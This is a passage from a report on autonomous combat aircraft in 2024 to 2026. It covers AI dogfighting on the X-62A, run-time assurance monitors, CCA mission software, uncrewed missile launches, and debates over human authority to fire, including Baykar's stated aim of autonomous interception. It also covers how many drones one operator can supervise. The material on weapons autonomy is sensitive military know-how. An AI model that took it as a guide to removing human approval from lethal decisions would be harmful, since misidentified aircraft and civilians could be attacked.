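Pilots' comments also changed the software's tactics. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, says that pilots found the software too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests. The software's tactics therefore came partly from pilots by the time it faced a crewed opponent.

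Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the software at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the software could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft, at least under test rules that included a minimum altitude and separation.

How well the software fought is harder to judge. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported that officials would not give the win–loss record, citing national security. According to Shield AI, before its software could fly, it had to score a kill in more than 90 per cent of the fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. These were requirements, not results against the F-16. There is therefore no public score from real flight to compare with the 5–0 result from 2020.

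Johns Hopkins APL announced that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, the service's top civilian, flew in the jet on 2 May 2024 while the software was in control. But in April, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, had acknowledged that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can fly software that nobody can fully check by putting a simpler program between it and the flight controls, a method called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two main parts. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and the main controller's commands, and a backup controller replaces or alters any command that would lead to danger.

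The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches a limit, because recovery takes time. Suppose the minimum altitude is 10,000 feet, the figure Shield AI gives for the X-62A tests. In this invented example, the backup controller takes one second to roll the wings level, then pulls up, which cuts the rate of descent by 100 feet per second every second. A jet descending at v feet per second loses v feet during the roll and v²/200 feet during the pull-up.

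| Rate of descent (feet per second) | Height lost in the roll (feet) | Height lost in the pull-up (feet) | Backup must take over by (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 10,400 |
| 400 | 400 | 800 | 11,200 |
| 600 | 600 | 1,800 | 12,400 |

A jet descending through 11,000 feet at 600 feet per second has not yet broken the altitude limit, but it can no longer avoid doing so. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour.

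Engineers can check this calculation and the pull-up manoeuvre without understanding the learned software. They don't need to repeat the check whenever that software changes, which suits a programme that rewrites thousands of lines of code between flights. The X-62A already had such protection from a system dating from the 1990s. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet nears one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot.

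A combat aircraft with nobody on board has no safety pilot to take over, and switching abruptly to a backup controller could ruin an attack or an escape. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A. Their program blends the main controller's command with the backup's, using a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the main controller's command passes through unchanged. The weight rises as the jet approaches a limit, and at 1 the backup has full control. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the program kept the jet within limits on altitude, g-force and airspace, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human was at the controls in these flights, so they did not test the program with learned software.

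Run-time assurance protects only against dangers that engineers can express as limits, and its effectiveness depends on how accurately they have modeled the aircraft. A damaged jet that pulls up more weakly than expected would need to start pulling up above 12,400 feet. A minimum altitude also cannot prevent a bad tactic or an attack on the wrong aircraft.

### Skyborg and portable software

While ACE worked on one demanding task, the Air Force's Skyborg programme tested whether the same autonomy software could fly different aircraft. In 2021 Skyborg, a set of software with open standards, flew on two uncrewed jets from different manufacturers, the Kratos Mako and the General Atomics Avenger. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that on both jets the software stayed within the permitted airspace and the aircraft's performance limits, followed navigation commands and made coordinated manoeuvres.

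Skyborg's stated aim was "full-mission autonomy", but those flights tested far simpler behaviour. In Penney and colleagues' categories, they covered core functions and perhaps some teaming, but little from the mission category. An aircraft that follows navigation commands inside a boundary is still mostly doing what people have told it to do.

If software works on only one type of jet, an air force must pay to develop it again for the next. Skyborg ran one system on two aircraft. ACE made progress on a related problem by running several programs on one aircraft, the X-62A. Engineers could replace one team's software with another's within minutes, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Neither programme had shown that learned combat tactics could move between different airframes. Makers of the later uncrewed wingmen would need both portable software and useful tactics.

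### How far a dogfight is a mission

The dogfighting software passes part of the test for mission performance. If an opponent makes a turn that no programmer anticipated, the software responds to that particular turn. It can also change its overall tactics, as when Lockheed Martin's selector switched from a cautious style to an aggressive one.

People still made most of the decisions that make up a mission. They chose the opponent, the airspace, the starting positions and when to stop, and they defined victory through the training rewards. The software didn't have to decide whether to fight, whether to save fuel for another task, or whether the other aircraft was an enemy. If the weapons had been real, the jet would have counted as semi-autonomous under the American directive, because people had selected its target.

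In the radar example, suppose an enemy fighter intercepts the mission-performing jet on its way to the fixed radar. Dogfighting software could help the jet survive, but a mission planner would first have to decide whether to fight, run or go around, given that the jet still has to destroy the radar. Dogfighting is therefore better described as one skill within a mission.

Members of the programme said much the same. Gray told Kohler that dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that flight tests of autonomous software could begin. DARPA wanted software to handle tactics while a pilot supervised the wider battle. Pope and colleagues point out that human pilots also learn basic manoeuvres before moving on to escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences.

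*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A flights left out: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air combat. The lack of real sensors may matter most, because the dogfighting software was given accurate information about the situation and hardly needed to estimate it.

### Beyond visual range in late 2026

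*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) explains that fighters now fight mostly at distances where the pilots cannot see each other. The pilot has to decide when to switch on a radar, which can give away the aircraft's position, and when to fire a missile at an enemy whose location may be uncertain. The Air Force flew a simple version of this kind of combat on the X-62A in December 2022, with one jet against one simulated opponent.

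DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), takes on a harder problem. DARPA's *AIR* describes the goal as software that lets groups of aircraft cope with real sensors, changing conditions, uncertain knowledge and deception. The agency plans to develop the software on crewed F-16s and then transfer it to an uncrewed combat aircraft.

The first AIR flight under software control took place in July 2026. A test pilot took off in an F-16 from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, handed control to the software and later took it back to land. The jet was one of a handful of F-16s that engineers had adapted under a programme named VENOM so that software could operate the flight controls and sensors. They did this without changing the jet's core software, and DARPA (2026) says the pilot can switch between human and software control.

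Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and the manager of AIR, told Aerospace America that the software would have the same sensors and the same incomplete information as a human pilot. Earlier software on the X-62A, he said, had "perfect" information and worked from simulations instead of live sensors. That is true of the ACE dogfights, but before Valpiani spoke, the X-62A had also flown with software that used live sensor data. Kohler reports that in April 2026 the software used an infrared sensor to steer the jet towards an airborne target. DefenseScoop (2026) counted 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. An intercept is much simpler than a fight with an opponent who is jamming and shooting back.

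Like a human pilot in training, AIR's software will start with dogfights, then face a single opponent at increasing distances, then fight two against two and finally four against four. In August the programme's new manager told Shephard Media that it had yet to move from single aircraft to groups. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, published in September, likewise described mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

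## Uncrewed wingmen that take tasks instead of routes, 2024 to 2026

In a fight, a pilot has no time to draw a route for another aircraft, so an uncrewed wingman is useful only if it can take a short order, such as to watch an area or go after an intruder, and work out the flying itself. The US Air Force's CCA programme aims to build such jets. In April 2024 the service chose General Atomics, the maker of the Reaper, and Anduril, a younger defence firm, to develop prototypes, according to Defense Daily's *General Atomics And Anduril Continue Into CCA EMD*. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A and Anduril built the YFQ-44A.

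Their first duties are fairly narrow. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force confirms selection of first autonomous fighter coming by year-end* (2026) reports that the jets will initially fire air-to-air missiles, take instructions from pilots in crewed aircraft and send back sensor data.

### Two sets of software in one jet

Each jet has two separate software packages. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy decides how to carry out the task. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026) calls flight autonomy "platform autonomy." Bradley, a former F-16 pilot, works for Shield AI, which sells mission autonomy software called Hivemind.

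A simple turn shows how the two packages divide the work. Suppose a jet is flying at 250 metres per second and the mission software asks for a heading 90 degrees to the right. The flight software has to choose a bank angle and work the control surfaces and throttle. In a level turn, the radius is

r = v² / (g × tan φ),

where v is the speed, φ is the bank angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At a bank of 60 degrees the radius is about 3.7 kilometres, the airframe carries twice its normal load (2 g), and the turn takes 23 seconds. The mission software needs none of this detail to ask for the new heading.

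The mission software does need an accurate model of each aircraft it runs on, because a plan that one aircraft can fly may be impossible for another. If it commands a turn with a radius of 2 kilometres at the same speed, the jet must bank at about 73 degrees and pull 3.3 g. A jet with a limit of 4 g can do that. For a jet with a limit of 3 g, the tightest possible turn has a radius of nearly 2.3 kilometres, so the flight software would have to refuse the command or fly a wider turn than planned.

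### A common standard for mission software

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard owned by the US government, connects the two packages. It is meant to let the Air Force install one company's mission software on another company's jet. Without it, the aircraft's builder would have strong influence over every later upgrade, a problem officials call "vendor lock".

A common standard can save more connections as the fleet grows. If every program needs its own connection to every aircraft, m programs and n aircraft require m × n connections. If each program and each aircraft only has to match the standard, they require m + n. With six programs, that means 8 connections instead of 12 for two jets, and 11 instead of 30 for five jets.

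In February 2026 the Air Force put mission software from two companies into the two prototypes. Collins Aerospace, part of the defence company RTX, supplied Sidekick for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI supplied Hivemind for the YFQ-44A. Officials presented this as a demonstration that mission software could be separated from the aircraft's hardware, in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

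Those pairings alone are limited evidence, because each program flew on only one of the two jets, though both suppliers told FlightGlobal that their software could run on either. A flight that month provided better evidence. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A took off and flew to a designated point, where Hivemind took over for a series of test tasks. The jet then switched to Anduril's own mission software, Lattice, and repeated the tasks before landing. Hivemind had also flown several very different aircraft, including General Atomics' MQ-20 jet and a Lakota helicopter.

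Swapping programs still takes a lot of work. Jason Levin, an Anduril executive, called integrating separately developed software a "significant technical endeavor", and engineers ran many simulations before the flight. Levin credited A-GRA with making the integration quick. Bradley argues that software upgrades built on the standard could take weeks, while hardware upgrades take years. Both work for companies in the programme, and measuring how much time A-GRA saves would require comparing this integration with a similar one done without it.

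### From a pilot's display to a manoeuvre

Airbus, which is developing uncrewed combat aircraft for Germany, describes them as "tasked" instead of "flown". In its example, an aircraft ordered to "scan a sector" calculates a flight path and manages its own sensors. The display can be as simple as a tablet, which an F-22 pilot used to control an MQ-20 in November 2025, according to The Aviationist.

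A hypothetical order shows what the software would have to do. The pilot outlines a sector 60 kilometres long and 40 wide on the tablet and taps "scan". The jet flies at 250 metres per second, and its sensors cover a strip 20 kilometres wide.

1. The tablet converts the taps into a message that contains the type of task, the corners of the sector and any limits, such as a minimum height. A data link carries it to the jet.
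2. The mission software checks that the order comes from someone entitled to give it and that the jet has enough fuel. If not, it sends back a refusal.
3. The software compares ways to cover the sector. Two passes along the long side and three along the short side both add up to 120 kilometres, but the first option needs one U-turn and the second needs two. With the 3.7-kilometre turns from the earlier example, the first takes a little under ten minutes and the second a little over 11. The software chooses the first.
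4. It sends the first heading, height and speed to the flight software, which turns the jet.
5. As the jet flies, the mission software sends sensor data to the pilot and checks whether its plan still works. If a radar appears inside the sector, it might bend the second pass around the threat and report the strip it could not scan.

A jet built for mission execution could fly the same two passes if somebody sent it the waypoints. In step 3, the aircraft works out the waypoints instead of a person, and in step 5 it can revise them. The pilot still decides that the sector is worth scanning and when to scan it.

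### American flight tests, August 2025 to October 2026

The published accounts of the American tests differ a lot in detail. The last column of the table gives the most reasonable reading of each account.

| Date | Test | Simulated elements | Place between execution and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | YFQ-42A begins flying | None reported | Execution |
| 31 October 2025 | YFQ-44A begins flying | None reported | Execution |
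| 11 December 2025 | Two Navy BQM-177As defend patrol areas | The lead fighter and both intruders | Limited performance |
| February 2026 | Both CCA prototypes fly with mission software | Not reported | Between the two |
| Early October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | The combat tasks | Performance within an order |
| 26 October 2026 | Several CCA fly in formation and practise air-combat tactics | Not reported | Probably performance |

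The first flights mainly tested the aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*, they provided data on airworthiness, flight autonomy and the integration of mission systems. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* reports that the YFQ-42A could take off and land by itself at the push of a button. It did not fly with mission autonomy software until February.

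Anduril gave a fuller account of its own jet's first flight. Janes quotes Levin as saying that the YFQ-44A "executes a mission plan on its own" while an operator "on the loop" monitors it, which is almost by definition mission execution. Anduril called the flight "semi-autonomous", meaning that nobody was flying the jet with a stick and throttle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously* notes that the Air Force disclosed little about what the jet did or how long it flew.

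The Navy's test in December came closer to a mission. It used the BQM-177A, a jet the Navy normally uses as a practice target, which Hivemind had first flown in August. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes two real BQM-177As flying over the sea off California, connected to a simulation that supplied two enemy aircraft and the F/A-18 leading the BQM-177As. When the enemy aircraft moved towards the patrol areas, the BQM-177As responded "according to their mission tasking".

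Shield AI (2026) went further, claiming that the jets carried out "coordinated defensive behaviors" and showed more advanced decision-making than in earlier tests. Neither account explains how freely the simulated intruders could manoeuvre or how often the defence succeeded. Prepared responses might have been enough if the intruders followed a few known paths, but if they could approach from anywhere, the software must have worked out at least some responses itself. The defending jets also received the intruders' positions from a simulation, so the test did not measure how well they could find real intruders.

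Mission software then flew on the CCA prototypes for the first time, Sidekick on 12 February and Hivemind on 24 February. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) lists "mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors" among the things Hivemind handled. An update might be a new goal or only a new set of waypoints from the ground. Even an aircraft at level 2 of the Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels can accept new waypoints.

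Two weeks later, Bradley wrote that the same flight had "demonstrated full mission autonomy", which is hard to reconcile with the company's reference to "initial" behaviours. Bradley also wrote that Hivemind "understands commander intent", an ability that would have met Britain's old definition of an autonomous system. Completing a list of test tasks does not show that software understands why a commander wants them done.

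Shield AI describes its Hivemind software differently depending on the customer. In a February statement about the Navy test, it said Hivemind can complete missions "without human intervention". A week later, in a statement about the Air Force's jet, it said Hivemind does so "as part of a human-machine team". The two descriptions are compatible, because the same software can work under different permissions, but they give different impressions of how independent it is.

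### An F-22 pilot gives the orders

Crewed fighters first flew beside both CCA in the summer of 2026, but their pilots did not control the uncrewed jets on those flights (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Pilot control followed in early October, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A. The Air Force plans to pair its CCA with the F-22 before any other fighter.

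According to the Air Force's announcement, the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" from the air. Stassis reports that the software on the YFQ-44A turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

The Air Force has not published the orders, so it is unclear how much the software had to work out. According to Airforce Technology, the service also did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or details of the software. The official description, "high-level", could cover an order to fly to a point and circle there, which an ordinary autopilot can do, or an order to keep intruders out of an area, which requires continual decisions about where to be.

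Shield AI later announced that Hivemind had carried out the F-22 pilot's orders. In the same announcement, quoted in Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, the company reported that several CCA had flown in formation and executed "collaborative beyond-visual-range counter-air tactics", which are ways for a group to fight enemy aircraft too far away to see. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes both the formation and the tactics as firsts for the programme.

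In an engagement like this, one jet might switch on its radar while another stays silent and moves into position to fire. If the enemy turns, the jets may have to swap roles. Software that made such changes itself would be well beyond executing a plan, unlike software that flew a rehearsed pattern in formation.

Little in the public account distinguishes these. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* dates the flight to 26 October and reports that Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft flew or which models. It is also unclear whether the software had learned its tactics in simulation, as DARPA's dogfighting programs did, or followed rules that engineers wrote. Shield AI said it expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day.

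### The contest to supply the software

The Air Force had not announced a main supplier of mission software by early December 2026. In February, Shield AI and Collins were the software finalists, and officials expected to choose an aircraft and a software program by the end of the year. In June, the Air Force instead sent both jets into production, dropping the "Y" for prototype from their names, and opened a wider software competition.

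Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that six companies won places in a six-year supplier pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI started in the first of two six-month rounds of direct competition. The Air Force planned to name one primary supplier by summer 2027, but it can buy licences from any of the six at any time. It will pay the full licence fee only if a company delivers a combat capability that suits Air Force pilots.

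The choice may come sooner than that. On 28 September, Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, said the service was "getting close to our mission autonomy down select", as Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* reports. A "down select" can mean a final choice or only a shortlist.

The June contracts also suggest that the Air Force wants autonomous aircraft that can work together. Shield AI (2026) announced that its contract focuses on several aircraft doing this "under human supervision", the kind of behaviour it reported in October. Paying for combat capability instead of a list of software features gives companies a reason to improve how their programs respond to events. This requires a good test of combat capability, but the published accounts of the contest do not describe one.

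### Three missile tests

Uncrewed jets fired air-to-air missiles in three notable tests between November 2025 and July 2026. The Kizilelma, from the Turkish company Baykar, shot down a jet-powered target on 30 November 2025. The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia, hit a target drone in December. The YFQ-44A fired at a target that existed only as data in July 2026.

The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) compares the first two. The main official account of the third is an Air Force release on DVIDS, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) gives more detail about the YFQ-44A's software than the Air Force does. "Not reported" in the table means that these accounts leave out the information, though the companies or air forces may have published it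 elsewhere.

| | Kizilelma | MQ-28 | YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Real jet-powered drone | Real fighter-class drone | Digital |
| Detected by | The Kizilelma | The crew of an F/A-18F fighter | Onboard software, according to New Atlas |
| Tracked by | The Kizilelma | The F/A-18F crew, who shared the data | Onboard software, according to New Atlas |
| Selected by | Not reported | Not stated; the F/A-18F crew identified the target | Not reported |
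| Authorised by | Not reported | An operator on an E-7A radar aircraft | A human operator, on the ground according to New Atlas |
| Fired by | The Kizilelma; who or what gave the command is not reported | The MQ-28, after permission | The YFQ-44A, after a human order |
| Outcome | Target shot down | Target hit | No physical target to hit |

The Kizilelma test is the strongest evidence that an uncrewed jet can find a real target on its own, because the jet's own radar guided the missile. The Strategist's account doesn't establish that the jet chose to fire. Crewed F-16s accompanied it, and The Strategist's reasonable guess is that a crew member in one of them most likely authorised the shot, since Baykar and the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control over a first attempt.

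Boeing's account of the MQ-28 test describes the division of work most clearly. The three aircraft took off from separate places, and an operator on the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28. The F/A-18F crew found, identified and tracked the target. Using their data, the MQ-28 manoeuvred into position and fired once its operator gave permission. The Strategist suggests the MQ-28 may have depended on the F/A-18F because it had no radar.

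The American test used a real missile, but there was no aircraft in the sky for it to hit. New Atlas calls the missile a "live" AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, but an Air Force spokesperson said it was inert (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). "Live-fire" therefore seems to mean only that the aircraft launched the missile.

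Anduril called the event an "end-to-end" strike beyond line of sight. New Atlas reports that Lattice sought out the target, locked on and computed an intercept course, but the Air Force release does not confirm these steps. Even if the report is accurate, engineers supplied the data the software used. A real target can hide in radar clutter, jam the jet's sensors or turn away at the wrong moment. The test is stronger evidence of the jet's ability to release a missile safely and pass data to it than of its ability to find and fight another aircraft.

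The release also contains two statements that seem to conflict. One is that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons", and the other, from General Dale White, who manages major weapons programmes, is that they can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if the sequence means the steps around a person's decision to fire. For example, after a human orders the shot, software might hold the jet steady, load the target's position into the missile and release it.

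However, "pilot-defined parameters" could mean one target that the pilot has picked or any aircraft inside a certain area. The second meaning would give the software a much larger role. The release supports the narrower reading, because it says a human operator makes the decision to release "any weapon system".

None of the three launches is good evidence that these aircraft can perform a mission, because people normally clear the airspace and arrange the target beforehand to make a test-range launch safe. The MQ-28 may have worked out its own approach and the YFQ-44A its own intercept, in which case each performed a small part of the task itself. The Kizilelma's radar work shows that it can sense independently, but a jet that detects a target by itself can still be following a prepared plan. The October flight with the F-22 involved no real weapon, but it is probably better evidence of whether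 a CCA can turn a task into a plan.

A second American launch followed in November 2026, when the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Carrying missiles internally makes an aircraft harder for radar to detect. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that testers had already carried inert missiles on the jet and checked that it carried out operators' commands precisely. The Air Force planned to fly both jets in the Emerald Flag exercise in December to show how they work alongside its existing aircraft.

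### Baykar's autonomous interceptor and the Western rule

Baykar intends to give its Kizilelma more autonomy than Western programmes currently plan for their aircraft. The company says the Kizilelma will eventually patrol designated airspace and intercept other aircraft there autonomously. The Strategist interprets this to include the decision to launch missiles, and suggests the airspace might be a free-fire zone, where anything flying is a permitted target. Two Kizilelmas flew in close formation autonomously on 27 December 2025, a far easier task than deciding what to attack.

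Western programmes generally leave that decision to a person. The US Air Force calls human oversight a "foundational principle" of its CCA. The Strategist reports that Éric Trappier, head of the French manufacturer Dassault, has stressed controlled and monitored AI for the uncrewed aircraft that will accompany the Rafale fighter. Airbus leaves the question more open. Its aircraft will operate within whatever level of autonomy people grant them.

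Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, although many need approval from senior officials. New Atlas therefore goes too far in describing the American position as a standard protocol that forbids autonomous weapon release. The rule for CCA is the programme's own, and the Air Force could change it without new technology, provided it obtained any approval it needed.

One argument for letting the aircraft fire on its own is speed. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined 600 metres per second and a human takes ten seconds to approve a shot, they come 6 kilometres closer in that time. That is a tenth of the distance if they started 60 kilometres apart, and all of it if they started 6 kilometres apart. At the long ranges where CCA are meant to fight, a pilot who can see the situation developing could often approve a shot early enough, so the argument is much stronger for close combat.

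Jamming is a more serious difficulty for the Western approach. An aircraft that needs human permission for every shot cannot fire when it loses its link, so an enemy could disarm a patrol without shooting anything down. Former US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall has acknowledged that opponents with fully autonomous combat aircraft would make it harder for the West to keep humans in charge. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to offer autonomy. The Strategist predicts that the Kizilelma will appeal to buyers who insist less on human permission.

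The main reason to require a human decision is the risk of attacking the wrong aircraft. An airliner could stray into a patrol zone, or a damaged friendly fighter could return through it without a working radio. A person may know about the damaged fighter from a source the uncrewed jet cannot receive. A free-fire zone reduces the risk by keeping other traffic out, but people have to enforce it, and they choose its borders before they know who will cross them. Air combat is also unpredictable, and success against a target drone on a range is weak evidence of how software would assess a confusing encounter in a war.

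Jamming can also weaken the case for autonomous firing. The MQ-28 in the December test received its target data from another aircraft. If jamming had cut its links, it would have lost the target as well as permission to shoot, so authority to fire without that permission would have been of little use. The Kizilelma could have kept tracking with its own radar, but a radar track gives an aircraft's position and speed and does not by itself establish whose aircraft it is.

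## Human control of an aircraft that changes its own plan

A commander who sends out an aircraft with a fixed plan can read in advance everything it is meant to do. In the radar example, the commander approves a route and a list of fallbacks for the plan-executing jet. Nobody can approve the mission-performing jet's northern detour before take-off, because its software computes the detour only after the second radar appears. The commander instead approves a goal, some limits and a scale of values, and so accepts any action the software might choose within them.

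*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, ranks forms of control by how much detail a person has to supply. Below full manual control, a person can program each task and its settings, pick a stored sequence from a "playbook", or give only a goal. Giving goals should mean less work, but people who line up a series of tasks for a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing, so the report calls for extra measures to keep them informed. Ernst and colleagues expect that managing the tasks of uncrewed escorts will become a main function of fighter pilots and that flying will become less important.

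### Before, during and after the flight

Before take-off, a commander can limit where and for how long an adaptive aircraft operates, restrict the types of target it may attack, and prohibit certain actions entirely. Some of these limits are more dependable than others. Software can apply limits on area and duration with a navigation system and a clock, although jamming can disrupt satellite navigation. A limit on target type works only if the software recognises the target correctly.

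Tight limits on area and time also reduce the harm from recognition errors. Suppose a jet may attack any radar of a certain type, and its software sometimes mistakes a civilian ship's radar for one. If ships switch on their radars at random across a region, the expected number of chances to make that mistake is proportional to the permitted area multiplied by the permitted time. Without any improvement in the software, cutting the area from 10,000 to 2,500 square kilometres and the time from four hours to one reduces that number by a factor of 16.

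During the flight, a person can approve an action, veto it or recall the aircraft. Approval and veto differ most when the operator is busy, because an aircraft that needs approval does not attack if the operator misses the request, while one that needs only the absence of a veto attacks unless the operator stops it in time.

Replanning makes approval harder to define. Suppose the operator approves the northern detour, but the truck-mounted radar then moves and the software computes a wider detour. Designers have to decide whether the earlier approval still applies. Requiring a new approval for every small change would overload the operator with requests, but if an approval covers too much, the aircraft may do things the operator never considered. One workable rule would be for the software to ask again only when the new plan leaves an agreed corridor or adds a target.

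After a flight, investigators can explain most of the plan-executing jet's behaviour from a log of which trigger occurred and which fallback followed. For the mission-performing jet, they also need records of the software's estimate of the situation at each step, the options it compared, the limits in force and every human instruction. Without these, they could see that the jet turned north but not whether the cause was a bad threat model, a loose limit or a missed message. Learned software makes the jet's behaviour harder to explain. According to the U.S. Air Force report, simple logical rules can explain a system's behaviour, while a deep neural network may offer little explanation of how it reached a conclusion.

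### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Air forces want one person to direct several aircraft. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper that covers the supervision of aircraft teams, DARPA reported in 2019 that military drones still needed at least one operator each. The usual estimate of how far this could change comes from research on ground robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. The number of robots that one person can handle, called the fan-out, is

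fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a jet can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. While the first jet flies alone, the operator has just enough time to attend to three others before returning to it.

That schedule leaves no time to rest, think or recover from a mistake. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The operator in this example is busy 100 per cent of the time with four jets and 75 per cent with three, so staying under 70 per cent means supervising no more than two.

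Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time to the formula. A jet may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. The revised formula is

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

The invented cases below apply it, with times in seconds.

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out | Whole aircraft |
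|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal conditions | 60 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The operator is sometimes late | 60 | 20 | 20 | 2.5 | 2 |
| An unexpected radar appears | 30 | 40 | 20 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Software that can replan, on a quiet day | 300 | 20 | 20 | 8.5 | 8 |

The last row shows why air forces want aircraft that perform missions. Software that handles most problems itself lengthens the neglect time, so one person can supervise more aircraft. But the formula uses averages, and surprises in combat often affect a whole group together. If jamming or a new radar means all eight jets need help at once, and each needs 40 seconds, the last one waits 280 seconds. At 250 metres per second, it flies 70 kilometres in that time.

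Cummings and Mitchell studied the effect of waiting in an experiment where 12 people, mostly officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft followed prepared plans, which the participants had to change when something unexpected happened. Allowing for waiting reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can control, by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the display helped. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in missions with seven replanning events and 72 per cent in missions with 13.

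The most automated version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, but its predicted fan-out still fell by 36 per cent. In another version, the computer pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed immediate help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the results show that advice about future problems can distract operators from current ones.

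Misjudging what the aircraft can do further reduces the number one operator can control, known as fan-out. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. In the study, the two most common older formulas overestimated fan-out, and the paper's model predicts a larger shortfall as the gap between the actual and believed times grows. This matters for adaptive aircraft because their abilities vary with the situation. Operators will check a jet too often if they underestimate it and leave it alone when it needs help if they overestimate it.

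### What happened when pilots directed several aircraft

The US Air Force now believes one crewed fighter can control more uncrewed aircraft than it once thought, and with less sophisticated autonomy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, Major General Joseph Kunkel attributed this to tests and simulations in January 2025 but said the number of aircraft was classified.

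Public examples involve small groups of aircraft. Air Combat Command's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* describes a training scenario in which an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58A drones. A workload model by Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, allowed a pilot up to three drones in a fight against four enemies. McGuire and Monarrez had operators of the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, handle emergencies such as engine failures on four simulated aircraft, and concluded that the operators were not yet ready to control several aircraft at once.

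Operators' own estimates are higher. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with advisory software and 6.83 without it. These estimates measure confidence, which may differ from ability.

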